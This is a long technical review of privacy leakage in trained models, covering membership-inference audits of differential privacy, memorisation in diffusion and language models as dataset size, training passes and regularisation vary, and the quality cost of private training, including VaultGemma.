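The usual calculation of ε assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Sampling in this way is slow on large datasets, so many developers shuffle the records once per pass and split them into fixed batches, but report ε as if they had sampled independently.

With 10,000 records and batches of 100, random sampling leaves any given record out of an entire pass 37% of the time, which adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass. Nobody has yet worked out the exact guarantee for shuffled training, so auditing is the main way to measure the difference in privacy.

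Annamalai and colleagues audited the settings used for a published private version of the language model BERT. The stated ε was 3, but they measured at least 12.7. One record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 20 at ε = 3 and over 300,000 at ε = 12.7. Across their tests, the measured ε was up to about four times the stated one. The gap was much smaller with large batches or a weaker attacker.

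Annamalai and colleagues found that two common variations on shuffling leaked up to ten times the stated ε. At a stated ε of 0.1, they measured 0.29 for shuffling only part of the data at a time, and 1.00 for cutting the data into batches and then shuffling the order of the batches.

### Audits of generators

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Audits of generators have mainly covered language models, including Steinke and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2, the tests with planted passages in Gemma 3 1B, and Marek and colleagues' attacks on Pythia. Jamie Hayes and others have also run LiRA on language models trained on datasets of different sizes. For image generators, the nearest equivalent is Sebag and colleagues' comparison of private GANs and diffusion models on MNIST, which reports averages over all the images.

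Two studies concern models trained on patients' histories. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks on Llemr, a language model fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records. The researchers did not retrain the model, so they could not compare versions with and without a given patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a test that gives the model part of a patient's history and checks whether its output reveals that the patient was in the training data. A model fails if the history that reveals this could belong to only one person, for example because it contains a unique diagnosis.

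Knolle and colleagues say that their method would work on generators with little change, but leave that audit to future work because of the computing it would need. Auditors would also need different canaries, since many generators learn without labels, which makes a mislabelled image no different from any other. The same is true of self-supervised classifiers, for which unusual images were the effective canaries. For a hospital's diffusion model, these would be scans of patients with rare anatomy or conditions.

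## How leakage changes with the number of training records

Without differential privacy, models trained on more records usually leak less, in large part because each record is repeated fewer times during training. A generator needs a certain amount of training to produce good output, so it passes through a small dataset many more times than a large one. Diffusion models start to copy their training images only after long training, and the copying starts later when there are more images. Language models trained on each record once leak fairly little, but they leak much more after a few further passes. Extra data protects typical records far better than unusual ones, and the most exposed record in a large dataset can still be easy to identify.

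### Why perfect training would produce only copies

During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy image z and estimates the clean image behind it. If z is a training image plus noise of standard deviation σ, one function gives the lowest possible error on the n training images x₁ to xₙ:

D(z) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

The estimate is a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on those closest to z. Suppose there are two training images, at distances 10 and 12 from z. If σ is 10, their weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the estimate is a blend. If σ is 1, the nearer image has over three billion times the weight of the other, so the estimate is almost exactly that image.

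A diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly could only copy them, because generation ends at very low noise, where a perfect fit always leads to a training image. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training label and still be accurate on new images. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) asked why real diffusion models nevertheless produce new images. To do so, a model must fit its training images imperfectly, and the number of training records largely determines how closely it fits them.

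### When good images appear and when copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a 4-million-parameter network on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images, measured their quality, and counted as copies those whose distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of their distance to the second nearest.

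Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies appeared only later, after about 300n steps, where n is the number of photographs. With 1,024 photographs, none of the model's images were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million.

The counting rule misses a perfect copy of a training image that has a near-duplicate in the training set, because the copy is about equally close to both images. Models copy duplicated images most readily, and a hospital that holds several scans of each patient has many near-duplicates.

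Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay with a simpler model that they can solve exactly, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer and p adjustable units:

1. During training, the weights approach their final values along many separate directions, each at its own speed. The remaining distance along a direction shrinks as e^(−cλτ/p), where τ is the training time, c is a constant, and λ measures how strongly the training data push in that direction.
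2. A few directions describe the general shape of the data. Their λ is proportional to p, so the time they take does not depend on n.
3. Other directions describe details of individual training records. When p is much larger than n, their λ is proportional to p/n, so the time they take is proportional to n.
4. When n exceeds p, the network no longer has the capacity to reproduce its records, and copying does not appear however long training lasts. Some overfitting remains.

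Each record contributes 1/n of the average training error, so as the dataset grows, fitting one record's details reduces that error by less, while fitting what all the records share reduces it by as much as before.

The training set size above which real networks never copy training records depends on the model and the data. Gu and colleagues trained a diffusion model of about 56 million parameters on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies, even after 12,000 passes through them.

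### Stopping early as a regulariser

Stopping training after the images become good but before the model starts copying its training images regularises the model without reducing image quality. The time between these two points grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The table applies the rule of Bonnaire and colleagues to their 4-million-parameter network, which reached good quality after about 100,000 steps with batches of up to 512 images.

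| Training images | Steps until copying starts | As a multiple of the steps needed for good images | Passes over the data by step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1,024 | 307,000 | 3 | 50,000 |
| 8,192 | 2.5 million | 25 | 6,250 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 | 1,560 |

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 brain scans uses the same training settings as a project that trained on 10,000 scans for 800,000 steps. With 10,000 scans, the model would start copying its training data at about 3 million steps, so the project stopped well before then. With 1,000 scans, copying would start at about 300,000 steps, so the hospital's model would copy patients' scans for most of the run. With fewer than about 333 scans, a model would start copying before it produced good images.

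The hospital cannot use the figure of 300, because it comes from one network, one optimiser and one kind of image. Most developers train diffusion models with the Adam optimiser, and in a test on artificial data, Bonnaire and colleagues found that models trained with Adam produced good samples much sooner but also started copying much sooner. The hospital would have to find its own stopping point by comparing the error on training scans with the error on held-out scans, which leaves fewer scans for training.

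Stopping training before the model first copies a record still leaves some leakage. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training and test errors separate some time before copies appear. An attacker who measures the model's error can use this gap to infer which records it was trained on, so the safe period is shorter for membership inference than for copying. An unusual record may have no safe period. In Carlini and colleagues' canary experiments, the small language model had memorised its planted number long before the error on new text reached its lowest point.

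### Model size, learning rate and batch size

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated this kind of experiment on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with models of 3 to 201 million parameters. They defined the start of memorisation as the moment when the test error separates from the training error.

Memorisation again started at a time proportional to the number of images, then progressed more slowly on larger sets. Larger models memorised sooner but also produced better images. Smaller batches improved the best image quality reached before memorisation and hardly changed the number of passes over the data before it began. Higher learning rates also improved quality, and they made memorisation start earlier, though by less than the increase in the rate would suggest.

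Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling their network's width halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. A larger model therefore leaves fewer steps between these two points, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. Model size matters more for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, or for a very long time. With long training, Gu and colleagues found that a network with 2.5 times as many channels could copy a set about four times as large, roughly 5,000 images instead of just over 1,000. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also reports that larger diffusion models continue to memorise at larger dataset sizes.

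The two groups' results conflict on whether repetition fully explains the effect of dataset size. In Marion and Wu's runs, memorisation began after about the same number of passes, regardless of dataset or batch size. The main runs of Bonnaire and colleagues fit this pattern because 300n steps with batches of 512 come to about 154,000 passes for any n of 512 or more. But when they used the whole dataset at every step, with 128 to 512 images, the number of passes before copying still grew in proportion to n. They conclude that a larger dataset is harder to memorise even when the model sees each image equally often. The disagreement may be due to the optimisers, since one study used Adam and the other used plain gradient descent with momentum.

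Large diffusion models stop training long before they would begin to memorise the typical image, and Marion and Wu therefore consider their lack of memorisation essentially explained. But if an image appears 100 times in the training set, the model trains on it 100 times as often as on an image that appears once. Nicholas Carlini and others, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered photographs from Stable Diffusion by searching for such duplicates.

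Marion and Wu also found that image quality improved, worsened and then improved again during some training runs. They got nearly the same results on the usual quality scores whether they compared the generated images with training images or with images not used in training, even as the model went from generating new images to copying. A developer who keeps the version with the best FID may therefore keep one that copies its training data.

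### Weight decay on 1,000 and 2,000 images

Gu and colleagues tested whether weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make up for a small training set. They trained the same diffusion model on 1,000 and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using different strengths of weight decay and ten times the usual number of passes through the data. Standard recipes for diffusion models use no weight decay. The table shows the share of generated images that were copies of training images.

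| Weight decay | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 60.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.1% | 58.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0% |

The weakest penalties did almost nothing at either size. A penalty of 0.01 barely affected the model trained on 1,000 images but removed two-fifths of the copies from the one trained on 2,000. A penalty of 0.05 removed most of the copies at 1,000 images and nearly all of them at 2,000. The same penalty therefore removed a larger share of the copies when there was more data, and a developer with half as many images needed a considerably stronger penalty for the same result.

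*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that weight decay makes copying training records harder than learning the general pattern. To reproduce n separate records, a network has to switch its output abruptly from one record to another as the noisy input moves between them, and the switch becomes more abrupt as the noise shrinks. These jumps require large weights, which weight decay penalises, while representing the true distribution usually requires no such jumps. The paper also proves that a network whose size grows in proportion to n can reproduce the records, while the size sufficient to represent the true distribution does not depend on n.

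The same paper tests weight decay on artificial data drawn from eight clusters. With 3,200 records, light weight decay left a high rate of copying and a poor fit to new data, and a suitable strength improved both. With 10,000 records, there was little copying to prevent, and strong weight decay only made the model worse. Guo and colleagues' results on diffusion models are consistent with this, since their L2 penalty lowered leakage from models trained on 25,000 images but also made the generated images worse. An L2 penalty is thus most useful when data are scarce, but developers then also have the fewest held-out records for choosing its strength.

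The evidence that dropout can substitute for more data is weaker. In VAE experiments by Hilprecht and colleagues, a higher dropout rate protected about as well as four times the data. But *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025), which studies generators that produce the weights of other neural networks, reports that neither dropout nor added noise made the output substantially more novel without degrading it.

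### When a large dataset behaves like a small one

The number of records in a dataset can be a misleading guide to leakage if the model also receives extra information with each one. Many image generators, for example, take a label or description. Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a unique label and kept the training otherwise unchanged. More than 65% of the generated images were copies, compared with none when the model had no labels. With 5,000 images, assigning each image one of 1,000 labels at random raised copying from about 10% to over 90%.

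The labels contained no information about the images, but they split the dataset into small groups. With 5,000 images and 1,000 labels, the model has about five images to learn from per label, and with unique labels it has one. A hospital could split its data this finely by accident if it trained a generator on scans labelled with age, sex, diagnosis, scanner and date, because that combination may match only one patient.

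A more informative condition also makes copying more likely. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes diffusion models that generate a face from a noisy version of it. After 200,000 training steps on 8,192 faces, the smallest model produced copies 99% of the time when the noisy version was clear and 18% of the time when it was very noisy. With 32,768 faces, these rates fell to 52% and zero.

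Leakage also depends on the kind of image. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares models trained on 10,240 images from two collections. Between 23% and 40% of the output was copied from the training data when the images were celebrity faces, depending on the type of model, but almost none was when they were the far more varied ImageNet pictures. Brain scans resemble each other at least as much as faces do, so a dataset size that was safe for ImageNet may not be safe for a hospital's scans.

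Pre-training on public data did not remove the problem either. Gu and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, already trained on billions of images, and fine-tuned it on small sets of ordinary photographs, with the type of object named in the prompt. When they updated all the weights, 47% of the outputs were copies after training on 400 photographs, 11% after 1,000 and 0.2% after 2,000. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a small correction (rank 16) produced no copies at any dataset size. That is better than LoRA's result against canaries in language models, but counting copies does not show whether an attacker could still tell whether a photograph was in the training set.

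### Repeated passes in language models

Developers usually train large language models on web text in a single pass but fine-tune them for several passes on small private datasets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how the extra passes affect leakage. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models for each target.

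One experiment trained models with 140 million parameters for a single pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million documents. The attack's AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about 1 million documents and below 0.7 at both ends of the range. The fall at the large end is expected, since each document has less influence on the model. The low value at the small end is probably because the model had learned little, as a single pass over 50,000 documents in batches of 128 is only about 390 training steps. A model trained so briefly would not be useful in practice, so the low AUC does not show that small datasets are safe from leakage.

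To make a small dataset useful, developers go over it repeatedly, and leakage then rises quickly.

| Parameters | Documents | Passes completed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 of 10 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 1 of 20 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
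| 140 million | 524,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 13 | almost 1.0 |

The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same amount of text, but the one trained twice on half the documents leaked more. After the first pass, its AUC was 0.628, about the same as that of the model trained once on all the documents. Halving the dataset therefore made almost no difference until the second pass.

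Repetition probably matters because a larger part of each document's gradient reflects its own details after the first pass. Much of what the model learns on the first pass concerns language in general, and by the second pass it has already learned most of what the documents have in common.

Leakage depends on more than the number of passes over the training data. Three passes over 524,000 documents gave a much higher AUC than ten passes over 7 million. With fewer documents, the model has more capacity for each one, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the dataset size was fixed. The training schedule also matters. A model trained for a single pass over 7 million documents had an AUC of 0.678, while a model scheduled for ten passes had an AUC of only 0.573 after its first pass. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate.

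AUC rose with every pass, but the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not, and in some runs it was slightly lower after later passes. The extra passes therefore made the average document easier to classify without making the attacker's most confident guesses more reliable.

Ordinary regularisation had little effect on these models. Removing weight decay changed the AUC from 0.675 to 0.673. Removing documents that shared a long opening passage, only about 4% of the collection, changed it from 0.683 to 0.680. Neither result rules out an effect with repeated passes over the data, when models overfit more.

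### Records that are easy to identify but hard to extract

A high membership score does not mean that an attacker can recover the text. For the 140-million-parameter model trained once on 7 million documents, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their attack most confidently labelled as members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each member and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability for any member was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need roughly 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing that passage at least once.

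This gap is expected because membership inference needs far less information from the model than reconstruction does. However, the result comes from a single training pass over documents that mostly appeared once, so it does not cover a small private dataset that the model sees ten times.

The figure of 713 makes even the membership attack look more useful than it was, because half of the candidates were members. If only 1% had been members, the same attack would have been right about 2% of the time for documents that scored as highly. The results also varied between models. When Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models trained on the same document, the attack's chance of identifying it typically varied by about 14 percentage points from model to model. Long documents, those with rare words and those the model had seen late in training were easier to identify.

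### A power law for fine-tuned classifiers

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, worked out how quickly leakage falls as data grow when an organisation adapts a public model to private data. They took image networks pre-trained on a large public collection, trained a new final layer on each of several smaller datasets, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 reference models. For a fixed false positive rate,

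TPR − FPR ≈ A/S^0.5

where S is the number of training records in each class and A depends on the dataset and the false positive rate. The left-hand side is the attacker's advantage, so a hundred times more records per class cuts it about tenfold.

They derived the exponent from a simplified classifier:

1. The classifier stores the average of the S training records in each class and compares new records with it.
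2. Including one particular record shifts the average by about 1/S of that record's distance from the class centre.
3. The other S − 1 records are a random sample, so the average also varies by chance, by an amount proportional to 1/√S.
4. The attacker has to detect the shift against this variation, and the ratio of the two is proportional to (1/S)/(1/√S), which is 1/√S.

The protection in the third step, like that of an L2 penalty, depends on the attacker not knowing the other records. The ε of DP-SGD also shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a fixed number of passes over the data, but the limit it sets on leakage holds even if the attacker knows all the other records.

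The law held well for different pre-trained networks and for a method that adapts more than the last layer. Published results for networks trained from scratch showed more leakage than the law predicted. Most of the diffusion models in these experiments were trained from scratch, so the law probably underestimates their leakage.

### Who gains least from more data

The exponent of 0.5 describes the average record. Tobaben and colleagues also measured each record separately, using a classifier that detects tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. For the most exposed record, the exponent was only 0.27, so a hundred times as much data would cut the attacker's advantage on that record about 3.5-fold instead of tenfold.

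They then estimated how many records a developer would need in each of two classes for the attack's success to fall to the maximum that a given ε allows at δ = 10^-5.

| ε | Average record, FPR of 10% | Average record, FPR of 0.1% | Most exposed record, FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

The figures in the last column are very rough, because they extrapolate far beyond any dataset tested and the exponent for the most exposed record rose to 0.35 on the largest sets. The comparison also favours ordinary training, since a model actually trained at ε = 1 would leak much less than the ε = 1 limit allows. Even so, ordinary training on 19,000 records per class can match that limit for the average patient at a strict false positive rate, while matching it for the most exposed patient at a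 looser rate would take millions of records.

More data therefore works as a regulariser for records that resemble many others. For these records, it delays copying, reduces the number of passes over the data and makes each record's contribution less distinct, often without the loss of quality that a strong penalty causes. Feldman's long-tail argument implies that an unusual patient benefits only if the new records include people like her. If a hospital expands its collection from 1,000 brain scans to 100,000 by adding healthy volunteers, the one patient with a rare malformation is still the only example.

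## What differential privacy costs on small and large datasets

At a fixed ε, differential privacy reduces a model's quality more when the model trains on fewer records. In a test on 1,000 loan records, private generators produced data that was almost useless for training a classifier. Google, by contrast, has trained a language model with a billion weights at ε = 2 that roughly matches GPT-2, a 2019 model trained without differential privacy. Organisations with small datasets can lose less quality by starting from a public model, although critics question how public its training data are. The loss also depends on what counts as one record, since hiding all of a patient's data takes more noise than hiding one scan.

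### Why the same ε costs more with fewer records

With a clipping length of 1, DP-SGD adds noise of σ/B to the average gradient, where σ is the noise multiplier and B the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call this the noise-batch ratio. Larger batches can lower the ratio, but they also use each record in more training steps, so the developer has to raise σ to keep ε fixed. At first σ rises more slowly than B and the ratio falls, but larger batches hardly help beyond a size that grows roughly as n√(ε/T), for n records and T steps. With a hundred times the records, and the same ε and T, this limit is about a hundred times larger. Extra passes over the data also use up privacy budget.

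For a fixed number of steps, the noise-batch ratio is lowest when every step uses every record, although this takes the most computing. T such steps cost ρ = T/(2σ²), so the noise on the average gradient is √(T/(2ρ))/n for each weight. Suppose the model has d weights and, as the most favourable case, the average gradient keeps its maximum length and direction throughout. The noise then moves the model

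√(d/(2ρ))/n

times as far as the data do. The number of steps cancels out.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, ρ is about 0.021. With 1,000 records, the noise moves a model with a million weights 4.9 times as far as the data does, and with 100,000 records it moves the model 0.05 times as far. At ε = 8, where ρ is about 1, the ratio for 1,000 records is still 0.7. Real gradients are shorter and change direction, so training is harder than this calculation implies. Private training also favours small models, because the ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights.

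### Financial tables of 1,000 to 150,000 records

Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how much differential privacy reduces the usefulness of synthetic data on six public datasets, mostly about bank customers and borrowers. They built private versions of a GAN and a VAE designed for tabular data, and trained each at ε = 1, 5 and 10 and without noise. They then trained a classifier on the synthetic records to predict, for example, whether a customer would default, and tested it on real records. For the GAN's data, the table shows the classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Guessing gives 0.5.

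| Dataset | Records | Trained on real data | GAN, no noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.686 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.501 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.721 | 0.648 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.523 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.658 | 0.673 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.554 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.574 | 0.528 |
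| Census income | 48,842 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.734 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| Financial distress | 150,000 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.633 | 0.541 |

At ε = 1, the GAN kept 2% of its noise-free advantage over guessing on the smallest dataset and, in order of increasing size, 16%, 31%, 35%, 64% and 49% on the others. The datasets differ in much besides size, and each figure is an average of only three runs, which is probably why some private results beat the noise-free ones. Still, the GAN generally kept more of its advantage on larger datasets, as the arithmetic of DP-SGD predicts.

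Some of the loss of quality comes from closing leaks outside the training steps. The original GAN sorts numerical columns into bins fitted to the real data, which reveals something about the records. Zuo and colleagues replaced these with evenly spaced bins. On the census data, this and their other changes lowered the similarity between real and synthetic columns from 0.855 to 0.759 before they added any noise, and at ε = 1 it was 0.710.

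The private VAE did much worse. In the real census data, 23.9% of people belong to the smaller, high-income class. That share was 3.1% in the VAE's synthetic data at ε = 1 and practically zero at ε = 10, so a classifier could learn nothing about that class. One likely reason is that the noise affects the whole VAE but only the discriminator of the GAN.

Results from these neural generators may also exaggerate how much differential privacy degrades synthetic tables. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a simpler kind of algorithm still dominates private table synthesis. It selects some statistics, such as how often pairs of values occur together, measures them with noise, and fits a distribution to the results.

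The study provides little evidence of how much privacy the noise added, because its attack failed even against generators without DP. Zuo and colleagues planted one mislabelled record and trained shadow models to recognise synthetic data from a generator trained on that record. The attack was right between 41% and 55% of the time for every generator, with or without DP, and it most often gave the same answer for every dataset.

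### Faces, skin photographs and chest X-rays

The smallest medical case is a set of 924 photographs of three kinds of skin cancer. In *SoK: Can Synthetic Images Replace Real Data?*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it alongside 2,000 photographs of faces and 2,000 chest X-rays to compare GANs, VAEs and diffusion models, with and without defences. They trained classifiers on the synthetic images, tested them on real ones, and attacked both the images and the classifiers.

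On the skin photographs, a classifier trained on real images without DP was 73.4% accurate. One trained on images from DP-Sinkhorn, a private generator, was 56.7% accurate, while always predicting the most common cancer would score about 41%. DP-Sinkhorn also leaked the least, and an attack on its images identified 3.6% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers tried privacy budgets between 10 and 500, so the guarantee was loose despite the large loss of accuracy.

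Adversarial training, which adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a simulated attacker succeeds, had the best balance of the defences. Applied to Stable Diffusion with LoRA, it gave a classifier accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 74.0% for plain LoRA. The attack on the classifier identified 5.9% of members with adversarial training and 4.4% without it, a difference of at most about seven photographs. A defence trained against one attacker may also fail against another, as Aerni and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to each defence.

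Undefended LoRA was not safe on every dataset. On the chest X-rays, an attack on a classifier trained only on LoRA's synthetic images identified 40.6% of the X-rays used to train the generator, at a false positive rate of 1%. On faces, the same attack identified 1.2% of the training images.

Chung and colleagues varied the strength of the VAE's own regulariser, which pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, but they did not test dropout or an L2 penalty. Making the regulariser five times stronger cut the share of faces that an attacker identified from 26.7% to 14.2%, which is still large. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly changed (0.814 to 0.817). By comparison, training a classifier directly on the real faces with DP-SGD lowered the F1 score from 0.886 to 0.859 at ε = 100 and to 0.798 at ε = 10.

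In tests that apply both defences to the same model, DP consistently reduces quality more than regularisation does. In *LoRA-Leak*, for example, DP reduced a language model's quality more than heavy dropout did, but left less leakage.

DP also reduced accuracy more for some patients than for others. On average, the private classifiers trained on real skin photographs lost 6.9 percentage points of accuracy on a lighter skin type and 9.0 on the darkest. The classifiers trained on synthetic images lost 4.9 and 2.1 points respectively. Most of these synthetic images came from generators without a formal guarantee, so part of the difference between the two sets of classifiers is due to DP itself. The uneven loss under DP fits Feldman's argument that limiting memorisation hurts small groups most.

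### Borrowing from public data

A developer with few private records can start from a model pretrained on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it. The pretraining uses none of the privacy budget. If she also uses LoRA, she adds noise to far fewer numbers. In the formula above, fine-tuning 10,000 weights instead of a million makes the noise ten times smaller relative to the data. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text if the developer has enough records and computing power.

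The choice of public data also affects model quality. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing how to mix 16 public text collections before private fine-tuning. On mathematical web pages at ε = 1, the chosen mixture gave about 13% lower perplexity than an equal mixture. Weakening privacy by raising ε hardly helped with the equal mixture, so better-matched public data improved the model more in that test.

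Differential privacy makes fine-tuning less effective at teaching a model new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles on topics from that set, split each result into separate claims, and counted the share that the real article supported. All the evaluated Wikipedia articles were created after GPT-J's original training data ended.

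| Model | Articles about AI | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 kept none of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. On the science articles it kept about a third, possibly because the original training data already covered many of those concepts. The differences are only a few points and the scores came from an automated checker, although human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The private models often scored better on perplexity while getting more facts wrong, so a developer who judges DP by perplexity alone may underestimate the loss of factual accuracy.

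The larger dispute is over what counts as "public" data. McKenna and colleagues point out that developers collect much pre-training text from the web without asking the people who appear in it. An open web page may contain someone's leaked address, and a model may have memorised it before private fine-tuning begins. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security", because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left earlier knowledge largely intact, which helps the model's quality but suggests that memorised secrets would survive as well.

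The objection to public pre-training is less serious for a hospital if the public data contain none of its patients' records. If a model is pre-trained on ordinary photographs and then adapted to brain scans with differential privacy, the patients get the full stated guarantee. People whose photographs were in the pre-training set get none, and whether that is acceptable depends on whom the hospital's promise is meant to cover. Covering everyone requires private pre-training, and no hospital has enough data for that.

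### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. McKenna and colleagues worked out such laws for DP by training versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used batches of 1,024 examples and 18 noise levels. Because the error depends mainly on model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio, they could then calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size produce each noise level, without training a new model for every combination.

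Private training works best with much smaller models. Without DP, the usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but at ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, and the best non-private one about ten billion. Choosing the model size and batch size in this way gave similar quality to common set-ups with 5 to 100 times less computation.

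Extra computing also stops improving model quality unless the developer has more records or accepts a larger ε. With 100 million people's records and ε = 1, quality hardly improved beyond about 10^20 operations, which corresponds to a model of 114 million parameters. For a billion-parameter model, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting records from a billion people and using an ε of about 10.

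Even at a very loose budget of ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one without DP. Very small amounts of noise can stop a model from revealing a canary, but even noise that gives no useful guarantee can change how a developer should train and the resources needed.

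### VaultGemma

Google applied these laws to VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained with DP from the start and released in September 2025. According to Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The final error was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

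The large batch size makes this possible. Dividing 0.61 by 518,000 leaves noise of about 0.0000012 on each weight's average gradient. Across a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04, while the average gradient's length is at most 1. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so even a batch this large was a tiny fraction of the data.

The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without DP. The first three rows are standard test results from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The last two are the shares of claims in generated articles that Ramesh and colleagues found to be supported.

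| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

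VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on general knowledge, where it scored less than a third as high. On the science articles, it did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2's training data predate them. The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of DP, because Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe. Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, but even its smallest version is larger, with two billion parameters. That version also beat VaultGemma on every set of articles, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

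The privacy guarantee itself causes the loss of facts, because a private model can learn a fact reliably only if many records contain it. Ramesh and colleagues tested how many are needed by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even at 60 appearances. The invented facts came to only about 580 sentences per pass, so these thresholds apply better to small datasets than to a corpus the size of VaultGemma's.

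### Testing whether VaultGemma memorised its text

Google also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, which they defined as differing in at most 10% of the tokens. Every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorised a detectable amount. The rate fell with each generation, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues attribute to changes in the design and training recipe. Those changes do not provide a privacy guarantee.

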